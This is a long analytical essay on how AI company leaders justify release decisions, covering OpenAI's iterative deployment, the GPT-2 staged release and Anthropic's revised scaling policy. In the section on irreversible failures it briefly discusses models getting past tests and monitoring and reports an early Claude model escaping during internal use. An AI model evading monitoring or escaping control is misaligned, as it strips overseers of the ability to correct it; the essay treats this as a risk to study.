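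In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025), Sam Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects people to find new things to do and want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who thinks modern jobs are fake.

The industrial revolution is a less comforting precedent when one considers the people who lived through it. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Many workers spent their whole lives in the transition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, objected that the past does not guarantee the future, because sufficiently general AI could replace a large share of human work instead of moving people into new jobs. In *The Dream of a Gentle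 Singularity*, the blogger thezvi disputes Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything, writing that nobody adapts to decapitation or to competition from something sufficiently more capable.

Hassabis also cites the industrial revolution, but to stress urgency. He expects AI to have ten times its impact at ten times the speed, and told an audience at Stanford in 2026 that society did not have long to prepare. Like Altman, he expects people to cope, saying that humanity has "always figured it out when the chips are down". But the industrial revolution is a single case, and change was slower then, so it cannot show that they are right.

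In July 2024, Zuckerberg cited Linux as a reassuring precedent to defend Meta's decision to publish the weights of its largest model. He recalled that companies had once built their own closed versions of the operating system Unix, until the freely shared Linux overtook them. He expected AI to develop in the same way and argued that openness would make it safer. Linux is good evidence that shared software can win customers and that bugs can be found when many people inspect the code. It is weaker evidence about safety, because an AI model might help a user design a weapon, a risk that operating systems don't pose.

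### Other people's failures

Zuckerberg based his case on Linux, although his twenty years running Facebook were more relevant. Hassabis talks about social media as if Google were not part of that industry, although it has owned YouTube since 2006. Amodei used tobacco and opioids as his examples. OpenAI does cite one of its own decisions, withholding GPT-2, but as an example of too much caution.

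A company has good reasons to avoid discussing its own failures. Plaintiffs used Meta's internal research against it, and they could use a chief executive's public confession the same way. But avoiding the subject makes a precedent much less useful. An outsider can say that tobacco companies hid evidence, but someone who had worked on YouTube's recommendations could say which warnings managers received, what a fix would have cost and who decided against it. An AI developer could learn more from those details.

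### Google's late model card

Google tested Hassabis's advice in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and soon offered it to users of its free app. It did not publish the model card, which describes how a model was tested and what its limits are, until mid-April, about three weeks later. Google said it considered the first version experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It also said it had already run safety tests, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge on AI safety, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

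If Google's account is right, the delay did not break Hassabis's rule that developers should understand a system before deploying it widely. But outsiders had to trust that Google understood the model while the public was already using it. Google's explanation also relies heavily on the word "experimental", though a member of the public with the free app runs the same risks whatever the company calls the release.

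Hassabis had faced a harder choice in early 2022, when DeepMind had to decide whether to publish Chinchilla, its research on getting more capability from the same amount of computing power. Its ethics board discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous companies. DeepMind did publish, and Hassabis told TIME that one reason was that "we weren't the only people to know". In the same interview he said that DeepMind was holding back a chatbot, Sparrow, to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing its sources. So DeepMind sometimes delayed out of caution and sometimes decided that caution would achieve nothing because others would go ahead anyway.

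### Altman's own feed

By May 2025 Altman had written on Twitter that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs", as quoted in the newsletter jasmi.news. A misaligned AI pursues something other than what people want from it. In his essay that June, Altman explained that feeds understand users' short-term preferences very well, but keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. He used the example to argue that developers should first solve alignment and then make very capable AI cheap and widely available.

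Less than four months later, on 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app in which people made AI-generated videos and watched other people's in a feed. The distinction Altman had drawn for the Senate in 2023, that people use ChatGPT alone, did not apply to Sora. OpenAI voiced concern about doomscrolling and addiction (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*). Some of its researchers were uneasy, and one of them, John Hallman, wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary" (quoted in Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push*).

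In his launch post for Sora, Altman (2025) admitted that such a service could become addictive and that people could use it for bullying. He promised periodic checks on users' mood and controls that would let people tell the feed what they wanted to see. He also said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service.

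Few companies have said in advance what would make them withdraw a product, and Facebook set no such test for its feed. But the standard has two weaknesses. Users cannot know how their lives would have gone without the app, which is why economists used experiments to study Facebook. And because the majority decides, a feed that seriously harmed one user in twenty would easily pass.

Another of the principles is hard to reconcile with Altman's criticism that feeds exploit people's short-term preferences. He wrote that if a user truly wants to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI will help, because it does not want to be paternalistic about how people spend their time. But a person who asks for an angry feed may be expressing that kind of short-term preference.

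Four days into the launch, he announced new controls for the owners of copyrighted characters, said that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from video generation, and promised to fix missteps very quickly. Fixing missteps quickly works for a copyright setting, which a company can change overnight, but six months of someone's low mood is harder to reverse.

### Turning the comparison on the speakers

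Critics have used the precedents that AI developers cite to criticize the developers themselves. An essay in jasmi.news uses Altman's remark about feeds to introduce an argument about ChatGPT, which had become excessively flattering in April 2025. The essay's author argues that OpenAI knew how to make the model less flattering and eventually did. She thinks the real conflict was between safety and product goals, because people click "thumbs up" on replies they would not want on reflection. Social media companies faced much the same conflict when they ranked posts by engagement.

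The New Republic has compared AI companies with the fossil-fuel industry. The comparison is weak on concealment. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company spent years publicly stressing doubt. By contrast, the heads of the leading AI companies, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison is stronger on growth, because an AI company can warn about its models while training larger ones, just as an oil company can accept climate science and keep drilling.

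The comparison may also be apt for lobbying. Nguyen (2026), writing in Mother Jones, cites a New Yorker investigation that found Altman welcomed regulation in public and "quietly lobbied against it". The investigation referred to reports that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to scale back its AI law. OpenAI has said it commented on a draft in September 2022 at the request of European policymakers. A company can favour one law and oppose another without hypocrisy, but the senators who heard Altman call for licences the following spring would have understood his position better if they had known about those comments.

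After a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in 2026, Altman asked the public to tone down the debate about AI. The attack was indefensible, but Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, asks who inflamed the debate. People who compare their product to nuclear war should expect the public to be frightened, and they cannot easily start comparing it to Photoshop when that fear becomes inconvenient.

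Former employees are freer to draw on their companies' histories. In September 2026, Tom Siegel, who used to lead trust and safety at Google, called for a slowdown. He had spent years dealing with abuse of Google's products, a kind of experience that chief executives seldom mention in their speeches. After Google, he founded TrustLab, which sells online safety services, so he also has a commercial interest in the subject.

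### Warnings that are sincere and useful

Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates AI's risks to help Anthropic's reputation and sales. He told CBS News that people can already verify some of what the company says, that the rest depends on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can". Even if he believes every word, his warnings would benefit Anthropic, because about 80 per cent of its revenue came from businesses at the time, and businesses such as banks and hospitals want suppliers that seem careful. The benefit does not show that he is insincere. Siegel's business does not discredit his call for a slowdown either.

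A speaker's sacrifices are more informative than the comparisons they make. Anthropic gives up nothing by going on television and making a comparison with tobacco, but it can lose customers to competitors by holding back a finished model. Hassabis said at Stanford that if he could have waved a magic wand, scientists would have built general AI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it had taken perhaps ten years longer. That choice no longer exists, so nobody can hold him to it.

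In the same conversation, published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis also explained why a sincere speaker might keep racing. He called the industry a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two companies each earn 3 if both take time over safety and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 2 instead of 3. Hassabis concluded that some government involvement was urgent, but that it had to adapt quickly and should probably draw on advice from the leading labs, one of which he runs.

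The numbers in the example can change. If customers or courts punish a company for a careless release, rushing may earn less than 4, and the dilemma can disappear. Developers can influence this by agreeing on tests that outsiders can check, since each would then know whether the other was rushing. In the same conversation, Hassabis said that some of his peers sounded far too certain about the future, and that there might be ulterior motives behind some of the industry's messages, such as raising money. His listeners could fairly suspect him of the same, but they would still have to work out whether he was right about the race.

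## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Demis Hassabis wants developers to understand a system before they release it widely. OpenAI holds that developers cannot gain much of that understanding until people use the system, so a careful company should release early versions while they are still too weak to do great damage.

### OpenAI's argument from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI made this case in its 2023 plan *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to keep deploying less powerful systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which a very powerful system arrives before people have experience with anything like it. A gradual transition would let people find out what they liked and disliked about AI, and let governments write rules, while the stakes were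 fairly low. OpenAI added that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The last point is a reason to build more capable models, but a company could do that without releasing them.

The plan also said OpenAI would "significantly change" its approach if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race. Sam Altman repeated the case for early release, and this caveat, in a talk at Stanford, published as Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024). He called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best" but said it was important to "ship early and often", arguing that a company that built AGI in a basement while everyone else walked around blindfolded would be a bad neighbour. He also said that future events could make iterative deployment a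 poor strategy.

In its 2025 statement of principles, OpenAI added a theory about how AI progresses. If AGI arrives in one sudden jump, developers can learn little about it from today's systems, and can only practice by treating weak systems more cautiously than they seem to need. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the next, so lessons from one apply to the next. OpenAI says it used to expect a sudden jump but now sees progress as continuous, in which case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

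*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) extended the argument from what the company learns to how society prepares. Altman wrote that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. If a model could help someone create a new pathogen, society would need defences that work against any pathogen. As models get better at breaking into software, defenders need to use them to secure it. People can prepare like this only if they encounter each level of capability in turn. Altman said iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

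A developer may need only a few thousand users to learn how a product fails, but preparing a whole society takes far more, since people cannot adjust to something they have never encountered. OpenAI's case for releasing to everyone therefore depends mostly on the claim that wide release helps society adapt, which is much harder to test.

### Wildavsky on trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general argument for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988), holding that taking risks usually makes life safer in the long run. He contrasted anticipation, or preventing harm before it happens, with resilience, or learning from harm and recovering from it.

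According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky in *Risk and Safety*, anticipation requires people to know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. They call this "often impossibly" demanding. Resilience takes much less foresight, but it needs wealth, knowledge and organisations that people can use to deal with problems nobody predicted.

In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay on the book, the sociologist James Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a technology until it is known to be harmless. Wildavsky thought this sacrificed benefits that people could discover only by trying the technology, and wanted to judge technologies by their net benefit instead. He also argued that a system as a whole stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. An economy, for instance,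 can survive the bankruptcy of one company, and other companies can learn from it.

Wildavsky allowed exceptions. He preferred anticipation when people could predict a change and knew what to do about it, and he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses". A chatbot with 100 million users does not fit that description, because a defect in the model they share can reach all of them at once. Many small companies trying different products would be closer to what he had in mind.

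Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but said little about who would suffer the harms. A person hurt by an early version of a product may gain nothing from the improved one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar complaint when he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

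Short also doubted that companies' short-term interests would lead them to learn from their errors, and Meta's decision to end an unfavourable internal study without publishing it supports his view. Trial and error makes people safer only if someone is looking for the errors, and Short pointed out that many hazards came to light because scientists and governments were monitoring public health.

### How much a small trial can save

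Suppose a product has a 20 per cent chance of containing a defect that harms every user. If the company releases it to 100 million people at once, the expected number harmed is

0.20 × 100,000,000 = 20,000,000

If the company first runs a trial with 100,000 people, discovers any defect and fixes it before going further, the expected number is

0.20 × 100,000 = 20,000

The trial reduces the expected harm by a factor of a thousand. Years of laboratory work that missed the defect would leave it at 20 million, because the company would then release the product to everyone. This is the strength of OpenAI's position. But the harm falls because the trial is small, so the example supports releasing early to a few people and doesn't support releasing early to everyone. There is also a four-in-five chance that the product has no defect, in which case the trial delays it for 99.9 million people without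 preventing any harm.

The benefit of releasing early depends on learning from mistakes, which requires that failures appear early, that people recognise them as failures, and that people can undo them.

Some failures take too long to appear for a small trial to catch them. If the trial lasts three months and the defect takes three years to hurt anyone, the company will see nothing wrong and release the product, and the expected harm returns to 20 million. Fast growth makes this more likely. ChatGPT grew so fast that any harm that took more than two months to appear would have come too late for a small trial.

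A failure can also show early without anyone recognising it. A defect that seriously harms one user in 10,000 would produce about ten cases in the trial, each with some other plausible explanation, and about 10,000 cases after a full release. Even a fairly good chance of recognising the problem leaves a lot of harm. If the trial reveals the original defect, the one that harms every user, nine times out of ten, the expected number harmed is

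0.20 × (100,000 + 0.10 × 99,900,000) ≈ 2,000,000

This is a hundred times as many as when the trial always works. A company can therefore gain more by improving how it looks for harm than by making the trial smaller.

Whether people can undo a failure depends on both the product and the harm. Nobody can recall published model weights, for example. If the harm spreads, as Robert Tappan Morris's program did in 1988, the size of the trial no longer limits how many people are harmed. If the harm is permanent but stays within the trial, the trial still protects everyone except the participants.

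### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI's favourite example of its own learning is GPT-2. In February 2019, the company withheld the full model but let some journalists try a demonstration. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI described withholding the model as an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

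The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics working on language had reacted mostly with hostility. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI wanted publicity. Others defended the company before anyone knew how things would turn out. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not make sustainable progress unless researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

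OpenAI published a small version at once and larger ones in stages.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A list of misuses it could imagine |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

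Between the stages, outside researchers studied the larger models. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers in a Cornell University study found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. People had picked out the better GPT-2 articles before the readers saw them, as a propagandist would. By November, the Cornell team had given the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. This was a good reason to publish the full model, since it would add little to what a propagandist could already do.

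Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda by doing so themselves for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had found nobody misusing the model, only some discussion of spam and phishing, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

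Secrecy would not have lasted long anyway. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and intended to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. In August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet published a full-size model, but by November others had released larger ones. OpenAI still kept to its schedule to give future developers a complete example of a staged release.

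Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement and later worked at Anthropic, looked back at it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He says that every misuse OpenAI listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he expected. The most disruptive use, churning out poor-quality text to make money online, was not on the team's list. He thinks the team went wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do. Few such organisations exist, and misuse became common only once chatbots had made the technology easy to use.

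Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. By his rough estimate, the cost of training such a model fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024. At that rate, a developer that withholds a model may gain months to study it, but others will soon be able to afford to train an equivalent.

### Was the worry misplaced?

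In *Our principles*, Altman writes that worry about GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release, objects to OpenAI's 2025 account of this history. He wrote on X that the GPT-2 launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since the company released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Brundage accepts that immediate release would probably have been fine, but denies that this would have made it responsible, given what people knew at the time.

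Documents from 2019 mostly support him. When OpenAI explained its May release, it listed considerations such as how easily people could use each version, how soon others would replicate it and whether anyone was misusing it. These matter whether progress is sudden or gradual. OpenAI's account is at least right that the release was partly a rehearsal. Clark told MIT Technology Review at the time that researchers would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes AI, and that OpenAI was creating some. But rehearsing would also make sense if such AI arrived gradually.

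Delaying a release can be the right choice even if the model turns out to be harmless. Suppose that in February 2019 immediate release had a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and that a delay would prevent that harm at a loss of 2 units. Waiting would prevent 10 units of harm on average and lose only 2, so it would be the right choice. Yet nine times out of ten the model would have been harmless, and critics could say afterwards that the company had waited for nothing.

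One harmless outcome also reveals little about how large the risk was. Nothing would go wrong 90 per cent of the time if the true chance of harm was 10 per cent, and 99 per cent of the time if it was 1 per cent, so a harmless result hardly helps anyone choose between the two estimates. To show that the precaution was foolish, a critic would have to show that OpenAI's fears were unreasonable on the evidence of 2019, or that the delay had greater drawbacks than the company should have expected.

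Clark says that OpenAI did not run enough experiments to justify its claims about each misuse, although it did compare synthetic news articles with real ones. This criticism of the company's decision-making is fair, and would be just as fair if GPT-2 had turned out to be dangerous. It suggests that OpenAI should have done more testing before making alarming claims, but it does not show that the company should have published the full model on the first day.

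Altman's own principles support the same conclusion. He writes that OpenAI will err "on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relax its constraints as evidence comes in, which is a good description of what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

Brundage is mainly concerned about the effect on later decisions. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be setting a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting, and otherwise "just keep shipping". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi adds that AI is improving exponentially, so a company that waits for visible harm will react too late. If managers treat every harmless release as proof that caution was unnecessary, they will become less careful as the models become more powerful.

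### When the first error is final

The main objection to trial and error is that nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, applied it to AI developers in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that they must succeed the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone if it has the wrong goals. They can practise on weaker systems, but the methods that work on those systems may fail on the dangerous one.

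In the earlier example, a trial with 100,000 people protected everyone else. But if the defect is that the system escapes human control and cannot be stopped, a trial with one person may be as bad as a full release.

OpenAI's phrase "one shot to get it right" shows that it takes this problem seriously, and it hopes to avoid it by taking many small steps, so that no system is very different from the one before. This works only if the lessons from each step still apply at the next. But a small gain in capability can have large consequences, since a model that is slightly better at finding holes in its test environment may be the first to escape. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors.

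thezvi thinks there have already been several such jumps, including GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He worries most about a future jump in which safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. OpenAI plans to use several layers of safeguards, so that an accident requires all of them to fail. But if one new ability lets a model get past the tests, it may let the model get past the monitoring too. Four safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 10,000 times if they were independent, and as often as once in ten if the same ability defeats them all.

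OpenAI replies that it would restrict release, for example to trusted users, if the risks became unacceptable. This answers part of the objection, because iterative deployment does not commit a company to releasing everything.

However, OpenAI can restrict a dangerous model only if it realises in time that the model is dangerous. It would have to anticipate what harm the model might cause and how likely that harm was, which is the strategy Wildavsky considered so demanding. OpenAI's plan for the worst risks therefore depends on prediction, even though its case for learning from use starts from the difficulty of predicting what AI will do. Restricting release also does not stop a model from escaping while the developer's own staff are using it, as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did.

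The objection is much weaker for ordinary faults. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can fix the error and compensate the customer, and users will probably find it sooner than a laboratory would. thezvi himself supports iterative deployment for now, provided the developer can still switch the system off and uses what it learns partly "to figure out when to stop".

### Promises to be careful later

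OpenAI has said since 2023 that it will become more cautious as its models become more dangerous. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to a hypothetical promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Anyone reading that promise would wonder whether the threat becomes real at any single moment, whether that moment has already passed, and whether an oil company would ever admit that it had come.

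Alexander finds the promise more believable from OpenAI, because every bit of warming does some harm while a weak chatbot may do none. But he argues that even harmless chatbots bring dangerous AI closer by attracting money and competitors. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2043 to 2031. Alexander thought they had overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control such systems.

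He also points out that a gradual transition would require long gaps between releases, so that society could adapt to each system and researchers could learn all they could from it before the next one came out. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He writes that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

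Alexander then offers better arguments for speed than OpenAI gave. A responsible company with a two-year lead might do best to keep it and slow down later, when researchers can study models that are actually dangerous. Doing the research now might also use up the easy improvements, so that later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. And if a frightening but survivable accident happened early, governments would have more time to respond.

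He doubts all three. DeepMind and OpenAI each believed they were establishing a lead, but competitors caught up. Safety researchers told him they already had plenty to study in existing models. Most importantly, the plan works only if companies slow down just when their products are most valuable. He suggested that OpenAI commit in advance to specific triggers for changing course and state what it would then do.

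OpenAI published release thresholds in its Preparedness Framework and later loosened them. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Under the April 2025 version, it might release even a model posing a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. This makes some sense, because withholding a model prevents less harm when people can get the same thing elsewhere. But if every company adopts the rule, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Some experts praised OpenAI for at least making the change public.

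The change is some evidence for Alexander's view, though it does not show that OpenAI would ignore a clear danger. Tech Brew summarises a New Yorker investigation that goes further, alleging that the company systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. The investigation drew partly on notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs a competitor, wrote while he worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI's sincerity is hard to judge from its releases because so far it has usually had both safety and commercial reasons to release. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes how well the company's view of gradual progress suits its business. thezvi agrees that the safety case supports releasing models for now, but calls this "essentially a coincidence". Decisions in which caution costs money are more informative. When OpenAI's model for long-running tasks misbehaved in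 2026, the company stopped and added safeguards, but only its own staff were using the model, so it had no customers to lose.

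## The case for putting safety before release or growth

People who want developers to put safety first recommend very different strategies. Anthropic builds models as capable as its rivals' so that its researchers can study them. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a system it considered safe. Campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute want every developer to stop, or at least slow down, until someone has shown that more capable systems will be safe. Supporters of each strategy have to account for competitors who may carry on regardless.

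### Building frontier models to study them

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for building a technology it worries about. Nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and Anthropic thought researchers would find out mainly through experiments. It gave four reasons for running those experiments on frontier models:

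- The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model corrects its own answers against a list of written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods, and the models' behaviour, change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

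None of these reasons requires a company to release anything. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, by which time OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint kept it from setting off the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT's launch, but did not prevent that rush.

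This strategy puts safety first in decisions about users but comes close to putting scale first in decisions about model size. Anthropic admitted that research on large models could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

Anthropic described a range of possibilities, from one in which existing safety methods are nearly sufficient to one in which nobody can control a system more capable than people. It also admitted that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful AI exists. This admission is more awkward for the strategy because, if it is right, a developer could run years of reassuring experiments without learning which case it was in. Anthropic planned to assume that the worst case remained possible until it had enough evidence to rule it out,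 and to raise the alarm if its safety methods failed.

### Commitments with a trigger

Anthropic also promised in 2023 to publish commitments not to develop more capable models unless it could meet certain safety standards. It published them that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy relied on conditional commitments, which have three parts: a capability the company tests for, the safeguards it must have once a model reaches that capability, and what it must do if those safeguards are not ready.

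Biological weapons are the clearest example. If a model could help someone with basic technical training make one, Anthropic had to apply safeguards called ASL-3, which made the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. If the company could not do this in time, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

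The scheme works only if the tests give enough warning. The first version called for a safety margin wide enough that a test would give warning before an increase in computing power of up to sixfold could produce a dangerous model. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), the company reported after a year that it could not confidently predict this and had relied on rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

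Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but employees with access to a model's weights are among the more obvious people who might steal them.

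### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and removed the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, adds that some demanding safeguards, including a high standard of protection against the theft of model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the current text.

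The new policy has stronger disclosure requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The company also clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

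Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

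Competition also played a part. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost.

The employee who led the drafting defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The drafter accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that if the commitment had depended on what rivals did, the policy could have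 said so directly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any safety commitments from AI companies.

That last conclusion goes too far, because the old policy did lead Anthropic to build its classifiers. But Anthropic acknowledges that it could afford those safeguards. The promise to pause mattered most if keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. In 2023, Scott Alexander proposed that OpenAI commit in advance to specific triggers for changing course. Anthropic's experience suggests that such triggers can make a company prepare but are unlikely to stop it while it can rewrite them on its own.

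Anthropic now publishes goals with target dates in place of some firm commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records what happened to these goals in the first ten weeks. Anthropic met two of them by starting two ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on data retention. It then postponed the deadline for the first phase of the security projects from May to September, saying it had reassigned the staff to more urgent security work, and decided not to set a new goal on data retention. These decisions may have been sensible, and the public could at least see them, but an outsider still cannot tell whether Anthropic changed its priorities or missed a deadline.

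### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

One of the policy's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if AI doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace takes one year. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems in each model before the next one arrives.

Anthropic said it had met this threshold on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market launch. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single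 model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied private company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and thought the models of mid-July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, though it agreed with Anthropic that they posed little risk of catastrophe. A four-month delay in recognising a threshold would matter a great deal under a policy that tied training to it, because the company could have trained another model in the meantime.

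Twenty days after the filing, Dario Amodei announced a delay in pre-training, mainly to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment. So Anthropic did pause, even though it had dropped its promise to do so. Under the original policy, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic says it will extend this one if it is not satisfied in January, but it alone will decide what counts as satisfactory.

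### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to release nothing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its longtime chief scientist, left in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they called it a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. They wanted to keep product cycles from distracting their researchers and to protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

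The plan delays growth in users but not in capability. The founders intended to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but their statement gave no way to measure whether safety was ahead. Without users, the company has no reason to maximise engagement, so Facebook's history is of little use in judging it. However, it had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, and its investors will presumably want a return at some point.

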